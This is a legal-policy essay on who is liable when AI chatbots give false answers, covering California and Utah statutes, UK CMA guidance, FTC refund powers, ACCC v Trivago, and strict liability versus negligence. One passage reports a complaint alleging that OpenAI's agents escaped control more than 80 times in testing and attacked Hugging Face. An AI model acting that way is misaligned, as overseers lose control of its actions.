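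The reference to foreseeability may cause trouble because a company that cannot argue that its AI acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do, and both arguments can rest on the same facts. California Assembly staff added to the confusion by writing in their analysis that the bill seeks to rule out the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably". Courts will probably follow the enacted text, which allows evidence about foreseeability. The foreseeability argument should matter little for hallucinations, since developers themselves warn that chatbots make things up, but it will matter more when AI agents do something nobody had seen before.

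No court appears to have applied AB 316 yet, but California's own lawsuit against OpenAI could test it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI in the attack on Hugging Face and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI blamed the agents, California could cite AB 316. OpenAI might reply that the section concerns harm "to the plaintiff", a phrase that fits awkwardly with a case a state brings for the public. It could also argue that the attack was unforeseeable, although earlier losses of control would make that harder to believe.

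California's legislature passed AB 2575 in 2026 and sent it to the governor (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The bill covers AI that helps health workers make clinical decisions. It would stop developers and deployers from defending themselves by pointing to a worker's choice about whether to override the AI, an argument that AB 316 leaves open.

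### A guarantee that the shop never offered

Suppose the sofa shop's chatbot tells a buyer that her sofa's frame has a ten-year guarantee, when the real guarantee lasts one year. The frame cracks in the third year, the repair costs $400, and the shop refuses to pay.

| The shop's argument | Consumer protection claim in Utah | Negligence or fraud claim in California |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is to blame, not us | Barred | Barred |
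| Nobody here knew about the answer | Available if the statute requires knowledge | Available against fraud |
| We tested the chatbot carefully | Available if care is relevant | Available against negligence |
| She had already bought the sofa when she asked | Available if she claims compensation | Available |
| The chatbot's supplier was at fault | The rule does not address it | Available, to divide responsibility |

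In Utah, the shop's second argument could still defeat much of the case. The Consumer Sales Practices Act lists false warranty claims as deceptive only if the seller makes them "knowingly or intentionally", and nobody at the shop knew about the ten-year guarantee. The state could instead rely on the Act's general ban on deceptive practices, but a court might then have to decide whether that ban also requires knowledge. The state would have a simpler case if other customers had already complained about the invented guarantee and the shop had left the chatbot running.

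In California, the buyer could sue for negligent misrepresentation, and the shop could not defend itself by arguing that its chatbot acted autonomously. But the shop could produce its test results, show that it had given the chatbot the correct guarantee, and point out that her order confirmation mentioned a one-year guarantee. If a court held her 25% responsible for not reading the confirmation, she might recover $300 instead of $400.

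A fraud claim would probably fail in California for the same reason Bonnie's failed against the vending company. The shop would not need a defence to win, so a law that removes one would not help the buyer.

Utah's wording fits this example better than California's in one respect. The shop might argue that the guarantee was never its statement. Utah's rule addresses that argument directly, while California's AB 316 addresses the argument that the chatbot caused the loss. A California judge would probably see the shop's argument as an attempt to get around the law, but the text of AB 316 leaves some room for it.

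### The United Kingdom's approach

The United Kingdom has reached a similar position without a special rule on AI. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices in terms similar to the EU directive's, so a regulator does not have to prove that a business knew its statement was false or was careless about it. In a criminal prosecution, however, a business can defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable precautions.

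The Act also made enforcement quicker. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national consumer regulator, used to need a court to decide whether a business had broken consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide this itself, order the business to stop and compensate customers, and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A sofa shop with sales of £2 million a year could therefore be fined up to £300,000, though it could appeal to a court.

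The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplies the agent. The law firm HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that the new powers cover what AI agents do as well as human conduct. The comparison with employees goes further than the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce did, but this makes little difference because the Act does not require a guilty mind.

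The CMA's guidance is more practical than the American statutes. The CMA advises businesses to test an agent before using it, review its conversations with customers, and fix problems quickly. One of its examples is an agent that ignores a shop's extended returns period when deciding on refunds. Businesses should also label their AI if knowing about it might affect customers' decisions, whereas Utah lets most businesses wait until someone asks.

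The CMA also wants "a human in the loop" to check that the agent is making correct decisions. This is realistic for large refunds, which can wait an hour for approval, but having a person check each reply in a live chat would defeat much of the purpose of a chatbot. In its customer service example, the CMA asks only for regular reviews, which would catch the ten-year guarantee only after at least one buyer had read it.

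The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance is not legally binding. A shop could follow all of it and still break the law if its AI gave a rare false answer, though the shop's precautions would presumably help when the CMA set a fine. The CMA can also impose fines only where consumers are harmed collectively, so a guarantee invented for one buyer might not be enough. The CMA's first eight investigations under its new powers, opened in November 2025, were about online pricing and sales tactics, not chatbots.

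### Does the defence need a statute?

There is a good case that Utah and California have only restated existing law. Tribunals in Canada and Germany rejected similar defences without such a statute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of the defence succeeding anywhere and cited only one attempt, the separate-entity argument attributed to Air Canada. Even the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of AB 316's sponsors, describes the bill as clarifying what its opponents already agreed the law should be.

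A narrow statute could help companies blame the AI in cases it doesn't cover. A company in another state might argue that the defence must be available there, since California needed a law to remove it. A company facing a negligence claim in Utah might argue the same, since Utah's rule covers only certain statutes. Utah's Act weakens that argument by preserving all other legal rights and remedies.

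The main argument for a statute is that it saves time and money. The Children's Advocacy Institute expects AB 316 to prevent motions, appeals and disputes over evidence, and to encourage companies to settle earlier. The California Assembly analysis quotes the institute's estimate that a typical California appeal takes about a year and a half, not counting the trial. A large developer can pay lawyers to argue for that long about whether software can be an independent cause of harm, but a buyer with a $400 repair bill cannot. A clear rule therefore helps the buyer even if the developer would eventually have lost.

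The state's budget analysts were less sure that litigation would fall. They warned that removing a defence could encourage people to file lawsuits they would otherwise have avoided, and that each day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time. Both effects are plausible, but neither can be measured yet because there are no known rulings.

On balance the statutes seem worth having, because they place very little burden on honest businesses. Neither law requires a company to change its model's answers, so the FTC's objection to Colorado's law does not apply to them. Companies may also be more tempted to blame the AI as agents do more without supervision. Aesthetify was still using a version of that defence in 2026, and a regional court had to rule against it. A California judge could reject the same argument by citing one sentence of the Civil Code, and spend the hearing on whether the company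 had been careful.

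## Whether effects-based standards hold companies to account

The cases so far allow a rough comparison between laws that require fault and effects-based standards, which depend on a statement's likely effect on its audience.

| Case | Whose statement | State of mind required | Proof needed | Result | Sum at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (Canada, 2024) | Air Canada's | Carelessness | False statement, reasonable reliance, loss | Customer won | C$812.02, with interest and fees |
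| Aesthetify (Germany, 2026) | Aesthetify's | None | False statement likely to affect patients' choices | Order to stop; appeal allowed | €260 and costs |
| Liang (China, 2025) | The promise to pay was not the developer's | Fault | Breach of a duty of care, loss | Developer won | 9,999 yuan |
| Walters v. OpenAI (US, 2025) | OpenAI's, as a kind of publisher | Negligence, and actual malice | Statement that readers would take as fact, damage | Developer won | No damage shown |
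| DeepSeek, Mistral, Nova AI (Italy, 2025–26) | The companies' own screens | None | Missing information likely to affect users' choices | Binding promises | No fines |
| DoNotPay and Workado (US, 2025) | The companies' advertising | None | False or unsupported claim | Settled | $193,000 from DoNotPay |
| Pieces (Texas, 2024) | Pieces' advertising | Not tested | Not tested | Settled | Nothing paid |
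| Rytr (US, 2024–25) | Its subscribers', in the dissenters' view | Reason to know, after the reversal | Supply of a means to deceive | Order set aside | Nothing paid |
| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies (2026) | Allegedly the company's | None | Unlicensed practice, or a claim to a licence | Pending | An order to stop |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies (2026) | Allegedly the company's and its characters' | Wilfulness, for penalties | Misleading practice | Pending | Up to $2,000 per wilful violation |
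| Eleven states v. OpenAI (2026) | Allegedly OpenAI's, partly through ChatGPT | Varies by state | Varies by claim | Pending | Penalties and court orders |

Nobody in the table has proved fraud. Three people had to prove fault, and only Moffatt succeeded. Regulators and consumer groups did better where they did not have to prove fault, although most of those cases settled without testing the standard.

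But Moffatt is the only person in the table who received compensation for a false answer from an AI system. Aesthetify's patients received nothing, and DoNotPay's payment was for misleading advertising. Effects-based standards have so far been better at stopping false statements than at compensating the people who believed them.

### One wrong fee, 10,000 customers

Suppose an American bank's chatbot answers 10 million questions about fees a year and gets 99.9% of them right. In the other 10,000 answers, it tells customers that sending money abroad costs $5, when the bank charges $45. Each customer could have used a rival service for $5, so each loses $40, and together they lose $400,000. Nobody at the bank knows about the wrong answers.

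A fraud claim fails for the same reason as Bonnie's. It would be stronger only if an employee found the error and didn't correct it. If that happened after 6,000 customers had paid, the 4,000 who paid later could try to recover $160,000.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, the customers need evidence that the bank was careless, such as by failing to connect the chatbot to its list of fees. The bank would reply that a transfer to a relative is not a "business transaction", and that the correct fee appeared on the confirmation screen. Suppose the customers could win, but only 2% think $40 is worth a lawsuit. The bank then pays 200 people a total of $8,000.

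New York's consumer protection law removes most of these difficulties. In *Oswego Laborers' v Marine Midland Bank* (1995), a case about undisclosed limits on interest, the state's highest court adopted an objective test much like the FTC's. Customers therefore need not show intent to deceive. A customer who suffers a loss can claim that amount or $50, whichever is greater, and the state's attorney general can seek repayment for all affected customers.

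| Claim | Main obstacle | Who recovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Nobody at the bank knew | Nobody | $0 |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Proof of carelessness, cost of suing | The 200 who sue | $8,000 |
| Deceptive practice, individual lawsuits | Cost of suing | The 200 who sue | $10,000 |
| Deceptive practice, attorney general's lawsuit | The attorney general must choose to sue | All 10,000 | $400,000 |

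The 200 customers recover only $2,000 more when they don't have to prove carelessness, and the increase comes from the $50 minimum. An attorney general who sues under the same law can recover 40 times as much, because the claim covers customers who would never have sued.

### Losses too small to sue over

Private lawyers could also bring a class action, in which a few customers sue on behalf of all 10,000. Many American companies prevent this by requiring customers to take disputes to private arbitration, one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it had advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule that would have voided AT&T's ban on class proceedings. Justice Breyer, dissenting, doubted that any rational lawyer would take a case over $30.22.

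An effects-based standard cannot solve this problem by itself, but legislatures can combine it with collective claims. A 2020 EU directive requires member states to let approved organisations seek compensation or repayment for groups of consumers. The consumer organisation that sued Aesthetify could bring such a case, although German law would still require fault for damages.

The bank is also better placed than any court to repay people. It knows who asked the chatbot about the fee, who then sent money abroad, and which accounts to credit. A regulator could order it to search its records and refund the $40 without waiting for anyone to complain. This would be harder for the developer of a general chatbot, because the developer seldom knows what a user did after reading an answer.

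### Refunds after AMG Capital

American federal law makes refunds harder to get than the definition of deception suggests. The FTC Act excludes banks, so suppose the $5 answer came from a money-transfer app, which the FTC can sue.

Until 2021 the FTC would probably have gone straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets the agency seek a "permanent injunction", a lasting order to stop, and does not mention money. But the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes it as the agency's primary way of getting money for first-time violations.

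In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC cannot use section 13(b) of the FTC Act to obtain refunds for consumers. The FTC had accused Scott Tucker's companies of deceiving payday loan borrowers, and a lower court had ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court reversed that award. Justice Breyer reasoned that section 13(b) authorizes injunctions, which deal with future conduct, whereas refunds deal with past conduct. He also thought it unlikely that Congress would have put conditions on refunds in section 19 if the FTC could avoid them by using section 13(b).

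A jury had already convicted Tucker of crimes connected with the same business, but the decision did not depend on what he knew. Section 13(b) gave the FTC no power to recover money, even from someone who had acted knowingly.

Knowledge matters under section 19, which the Court left in place. Under this slower route, which remained open against DoNotPay, the FTC must first obtain an order and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The app's owner would argue that an accidental error is neither. The FTC could therefore prove that 10,000 wrong answers were deceptive and still recover nothing for the people who received them.

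If a company breaks an FTC rule on deceptive practices, the agency can seek refunds without proving dishonesty. Since May 2025 one such rule has banned businesses from misstating fees for hotel rooms and tickets to live events. Under that rule, the FTC could seek refunds from a hotel whose chatbot gave the wrong cleaning fee, but not from a money-transfer app that misstated its own fee. The guests and the app's users have lost money in the same way, so the difference is hard to justify.

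### Penalties and knowledge

The FTC must also prove knowledge before it can collect most civil penalties for a first violation. One way to do this is to send the company a notice about practices the agency has already found unlawful in cases against others. Millar and Marshall explain in *FTC Resurrects Penalty Offense Authority as Possible Civil Penalty Vehicle* that the FTC uses these notices to establish a company's actual knowledge that such conduct is illegal.

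The method fits hallucinations poorly, because a company may know that misstating fees is illegal without knowing that its chatbot is misstating them. The earlier case must also have ended in a contested order, so the FTC cannot use its settlements with DoNotPay and Workado here. If a company is already under an order, the FTC can collect penalties for breaking it without proving knowledge. German law is more lenient at this stage, since Aesthetify would pay a fine only for a culpable breach.

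States differ on whether penalties require wilfulness. If the bank had misled 10,000 people in Kentucky, it would face a penalty of up to $20 million for acting wilfully and no penalty otherwise. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but its statute counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was of a kind the law prohibits. This should make Arizona's case against OpenAI easier than the word "wilful" suggests. California allows up to $2,500 per violation even if the company did not act wilfully, though its courts consider wilfulness when setting the amount.

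Some states apply a similar distinction to compensation. In Massachusetts, a customer who lost $40 can normally recover $40, but a court must award between $80 and $120 if the violation was wilful or knowing.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees how large banks treat consumers, has the most finely graded powers, with higher penalties for more culpable violations. It can seek refunds for a deceptive practice without proving that the company knew it was deceptive. Before adjustments for inflation, the maximum daily penalty is $5,000 for an ordinary violation, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one. These powers depend on enforcement by the agency, which the Trump administration began cutting back in 2025.

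Requiring knowledge for a large penalty is reasonable because a penalty punishes the company and warns others, whereas a refund does neither. The bank in the example charged customers $45 after telling them $5, and returning the difference would not label anyone dishonest. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should stop looking for intent when AI systems cause harm. That argument needs to cover refunds too. Otherwise, the change will help regulators win cases without helping the people who lost money.

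### ACCC v Trivago: an algorithm on trial

In a case about misleading software, Australian courts found the hotel price comparison company Trivago liable and imposed a penalty. Trivago's Australian website displayed one price for each hotel in large green type, with other prices in smaller type beside it, and its television advertisements promised the "best price". The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued in August 2018, according to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*.

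Booking sites such as Expedia paid Trivago a fee whenever someone clicked on one of their offers. They made bids to set the size of the fee. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) explains how the software used these bids:

- It removed offers with a fee below Trivago's minimum.
- It gave each offer a score that depended mainly on the room price and the fee.
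- It displayed the offer with the highest score in green.

A hotel room could appear in green because the booking site had paid more, even if the same hotel was available for less elsewhere on the page.

### How the experts tested it

Computer science experts hired by each side studied Trivago's data for four cities on three dates, and agreed that the software had chosen a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of hotel listings. The green price was the cheapest or within 1% of it in 63.1% of listings, but more than 10% higher in roughly one listing in nine. When the green price was not the cheapest, the booking site offering it had bid a higher fee than the site with the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

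The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered overall. The ACCC's expert, Mr Bajanov, trained a machine-learning model to predict which offer would win. In his results, the fee accounted for 52.9% to 59.2% of the outcome and the room price for at most 1%. Trivago's expert, Professor Parkes, changed the prices and fees and checked how the winner changed. He ranked the room price first, at 45.5% to 60%, and the fee second, at 33.8% to 44.8%.

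Parkes explained the difference with an example about flats in his neighbourhood. They all cost about the same, because nobody would visit an overpriced one. A model trained on which flats people rent might give natural light more weight than price, but only because owners have already matched each other's prices. Bajanov's method similarly showed what separated winning offers from losing ones among those that booking sites had actually made.

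Justice Moshinsky did not have to choose between the methods, because the fee was very significant even on Parkes's figures. This is encouraging for anyone who has to prove a case about an AI model, because experts may agree on how often a system's answers are wrong even if they disagree about why it produces them.

### Why Trivago's intentions did not decide liability

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans business conduct that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be. Moshinsky first considered what Trivago's website conveyed to ordinary, reasonable consumers, and then whether that was misleading. He found that the size, colour and position of the green price suggested that it was the cheapest offer or had some other advantage. Trivago had added an explanation that appeared when users moved the mouse over a button, but he found it too opaque to correct this impression.

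The ACCC did not have to prove that Trivago meant to mislead anyone. The High Court of Australia had confirmed in *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013) that a company can break this kind of law even if it acts reasonably and honestly. Even a careful bank would therefore be liable in Australia for its chatbot's $5 answer, and customers could claim damages without proving fault.

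Google won that earlier case, however, because the High Court of Australia held that it had merely displayed misleading links written by advertisers beside its search results, without adopting their statements. Like Section 230 in the United States, this defence would apply much better to a chatbot that accurately quotes a misleading website than to one that invents an answer.

### The A$44.7 million penalty

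Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia set the penalty at A$44.7 million. Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million, and the ACCC at least A$90 million.

The two sides had estimated that consumers paid about A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost. Moshinsky reduced this to about A$30 million to allow for cancelled bookings. He also found that Trivago had earned at least A$53 million in extra fees. Trivago spent most of its revenue on advertising, and it calculated that its profit from those fees was only about A$1.7 million. Moshinsky thought a penalty of A$15 million, half of what consumers had lost, would look like an acceptable cost of doing business.

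Australian courts also consider how deliberate a violation was when they set a penalty. Justice Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed its website and algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental", but he did not decide whether its senior managers had known that they were misleading people. A company whose chatbot hallucinated could argue that the error was not intentional even in this limited sense, and would probably face a smaller penalty.

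The A$44.7 million penalty went to the Australian government. There was no evidence that Trivago had compensated anyone, which Moshinsky treated as a reason for a substantial penalty. Based on the figures in the judgment, customers overpaid by an average of roughly A$23 per booking, so few would have gone to court over it. The case shows that a regulator can secure a large penalty against a company for a misleading algorithm without recovering any money for its users.

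### Answers that nobody can reproduce

Trivago's experts could examine stored offers and a fixed scoring method. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its answers depend on the earlier conversation and on changes its developer makes. A customer who was told $5 on Monday may ask again on Tuesday and be told $45. The bank might then suggest that the customer misread the answer or provoked it with an odd question.

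Repeated testing is good at finding common errors. If a chatbot gives the wrong fee 2% of the time, a tester who asks 200 times has about a 98% chance of seeing the error. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 18%, and the tester would need to ask roughly 3,000 times to have a 95% chance. Software can ask that many questions cheaply, but it may still miss an error that occurs only with unusual wording.

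The company's own records are better evidence. The bank could search its 10 million conversations for any transfer fee other than $45 and find most of the errors in an afternoon. A customer cannot search these records, so the law has to give the bank a reason to keep and produce them. The EU directive does so by letting courts require traders to prove that their factual claims were accurate.

Courts can also refuse to accept a company's unproven account of its system. Trivago had told the ACCC that one part of its scoring method measured the quality of booking sites' web pages. Trivago called no employee to testify to this, and the Federal Court of Australia would not assume it was true. Likewise, a bank that deleted its chatbot's records should not expect a court to assume the chatbot was accurate.

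### Right 99.9% of the time

A bank might argue that no law should treat a chatbot as misleading when it answers 999 questions in every 1,000 correctly. Human staff make mistakes too, and some probably make more.

Much depends on which consumers the court counts. In Trivago's case, Moshinsky said it is relevant whether a "not insignificant number" of consumers are likely to make a mistake. Only 0.1% of everyone who used the bank's chatbot received a wrong answer, but nearly all of the people told that a transfer costs $5 would have believed it. Counting only those given the wrong answer makes more sense for a chatbot, because each customer sees only one answer and doesn't benefit from accurate answers given to others. EU law already supports this approach, since a single wrong letter to Mr Szabó was enough for a misleading practice.

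The argument about accuracy is more persuasive when a court sets a penalty. A bank that has reduced its errors to 0.1% deserves better treatment than one that never measured them. The first bank can still refund the customers it misled, and the total will be small if its errors really are rare.

### When nobody bought anything

Consumer protection law developed around buying and selling, so it may not protect people whom an AI system harms outside a purchase. For example, a free chatbot's misleading answer might lead a student to fail an exam or a patient to stop taking a medicine.

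Lawmakers and courts have extended the older rules somewhat. In Australia, a company can breach section 18 by misleading consumers into what judges have called "the marketing web", even if they learn the truth before they buy. The EU's broad definition of a transactional decision could cover a customer's decision not to send money to a sick relative because the bank's chatbot overstated the fee.

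Neither approach clearly covers the student or the patient. Private claims can be even narrower. Pennsylvania's consumer protection law, for example, lets people sue only if they bought or leased something and lost money or property as a result. Even someone badly harmed by a free chatbot's answer would struggle to meet that condition.

This limits effects-based standards, but stretching the word "consumer" further is probably not the answer. Negligence and product liability law already deal with physical injury, and defamation law deals with damage to reputation. Those laws may need changes for AI systems, but a court should not have to establish that there was a purchase before it can consider a claim about a ruined kidney.

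### Strict liability or negligence?

The remaining choice is between strict liability for every false answer that causes a loss and liability only for carelessness. Economists compare the two rules by adding the cost of precautions to the cost of the harm they don't prevent.

Suppose the bank has three options. It can do nothing, connect the chatbot to its list of fees for $100,000 a year, or connect it and also pay staff $150,000 a year to check the answers.

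| The bank's choice | Cost of precautions | Customers' remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Connect the list of fees | $100,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| Connect the list and check answers | $250,000 | $20,000 | $270,000 |

Connecting the list is the best choice overall because the extra staff would cost $150,000 and prevent only $60,000 of losses. If every customer claims, both rules lead the bank to make this choice. Under a negligence rule, a well-informed court would treat a bank that did nothing as careless, so the bank spends $100,000 to avoid paying $400,000. Under strict liability, the bank has to pay the total cost of whichever option it chooses, so it chooses the one with the lowest total.

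Under negligence, the customers bear the remaining $80,000 because the bank took reasonable care, but under strict liability the bank bears it.

Courts also need less information to apply strict liability. A judge applying a negligence rule properly would have to know which precautions were available, what they cost and how well they worked, and the company holds nearly all of this information. Walters lost partly because he could not name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. A strictly liable company has a reason to find good precautions itself, including ones that no claimant has thought of.

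In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell pointed out another difference. A company that is liable only for carelessness has no reason to consider the harm it causes despite taking care when it decides how much of an activity to do. The bank might use its chatbot even for questions that a simple table of fees could answer, because its customers bear the losses from the remaining errors.

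### Would companies switch their chatbots off?

The same reasoning can lead a company to withdraw a useful service. ICLE warns that a broad approach to deception could encourage AI companies to give consumers less information.

Suppose the connected chatbot saves the bank $60,000 a year after running costs. If the bank must also pay $80,000 a year for the remaining errors, it will switch the chatbot off. But if customers value the quick, correct answers at $50,000 a year, the chatbot produces $110,000 of benefits and $80,000 of harm, so switching it off leaves the bank and its customers $30,000 a year worse off overall.

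A bank could avoid this, for example, by having its chatbot link to the fees page instead of stating the amount, and still use the chatbot for other questions. The developer of a free general chatbot has fewer options, since it may earn almost nothing from an answer that is valuable to the user, and it cannot list every subject on which an error might be expensive. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for what a business's chatbot tells customers about the business's own prices and policies than for everything a general chatbot might say.

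### When most victims never claim

Both rules work much less well when few customers sue. If only 2% sue, doing nothing costs the bank $8,000 under either negligence or strict liability, so neither rule gives it a financial reason to spend $100,000 on a better chatbot.

If a regulator could recover the full loss under strict liability, even a 50% chance of such a case would raise the bank's expected cost of doing nothing to $200,000. The cost would be $140,000 if the bank connected the chatbot to its list of fees, so it would fix the chatbot. Legislatures that want more accurate answers may therefore achieve more by giving regulators the power and money to obtain refunds than by removing any remaining fault requirement from the definition of deception.

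Strict liability could also make customers less careful, since they would expect the bank to pay for any mistake. Courts can reduce this problem by refusing compensation to anyone who knew the answer was wrong. But expecting every customer to check every answer would be wasteful. If it took one minute to find the correct fee on the bank's website, customers would spend about 167,000 hours a year checking 10 million answers. The bank could prevent most of the errors for $100,000.
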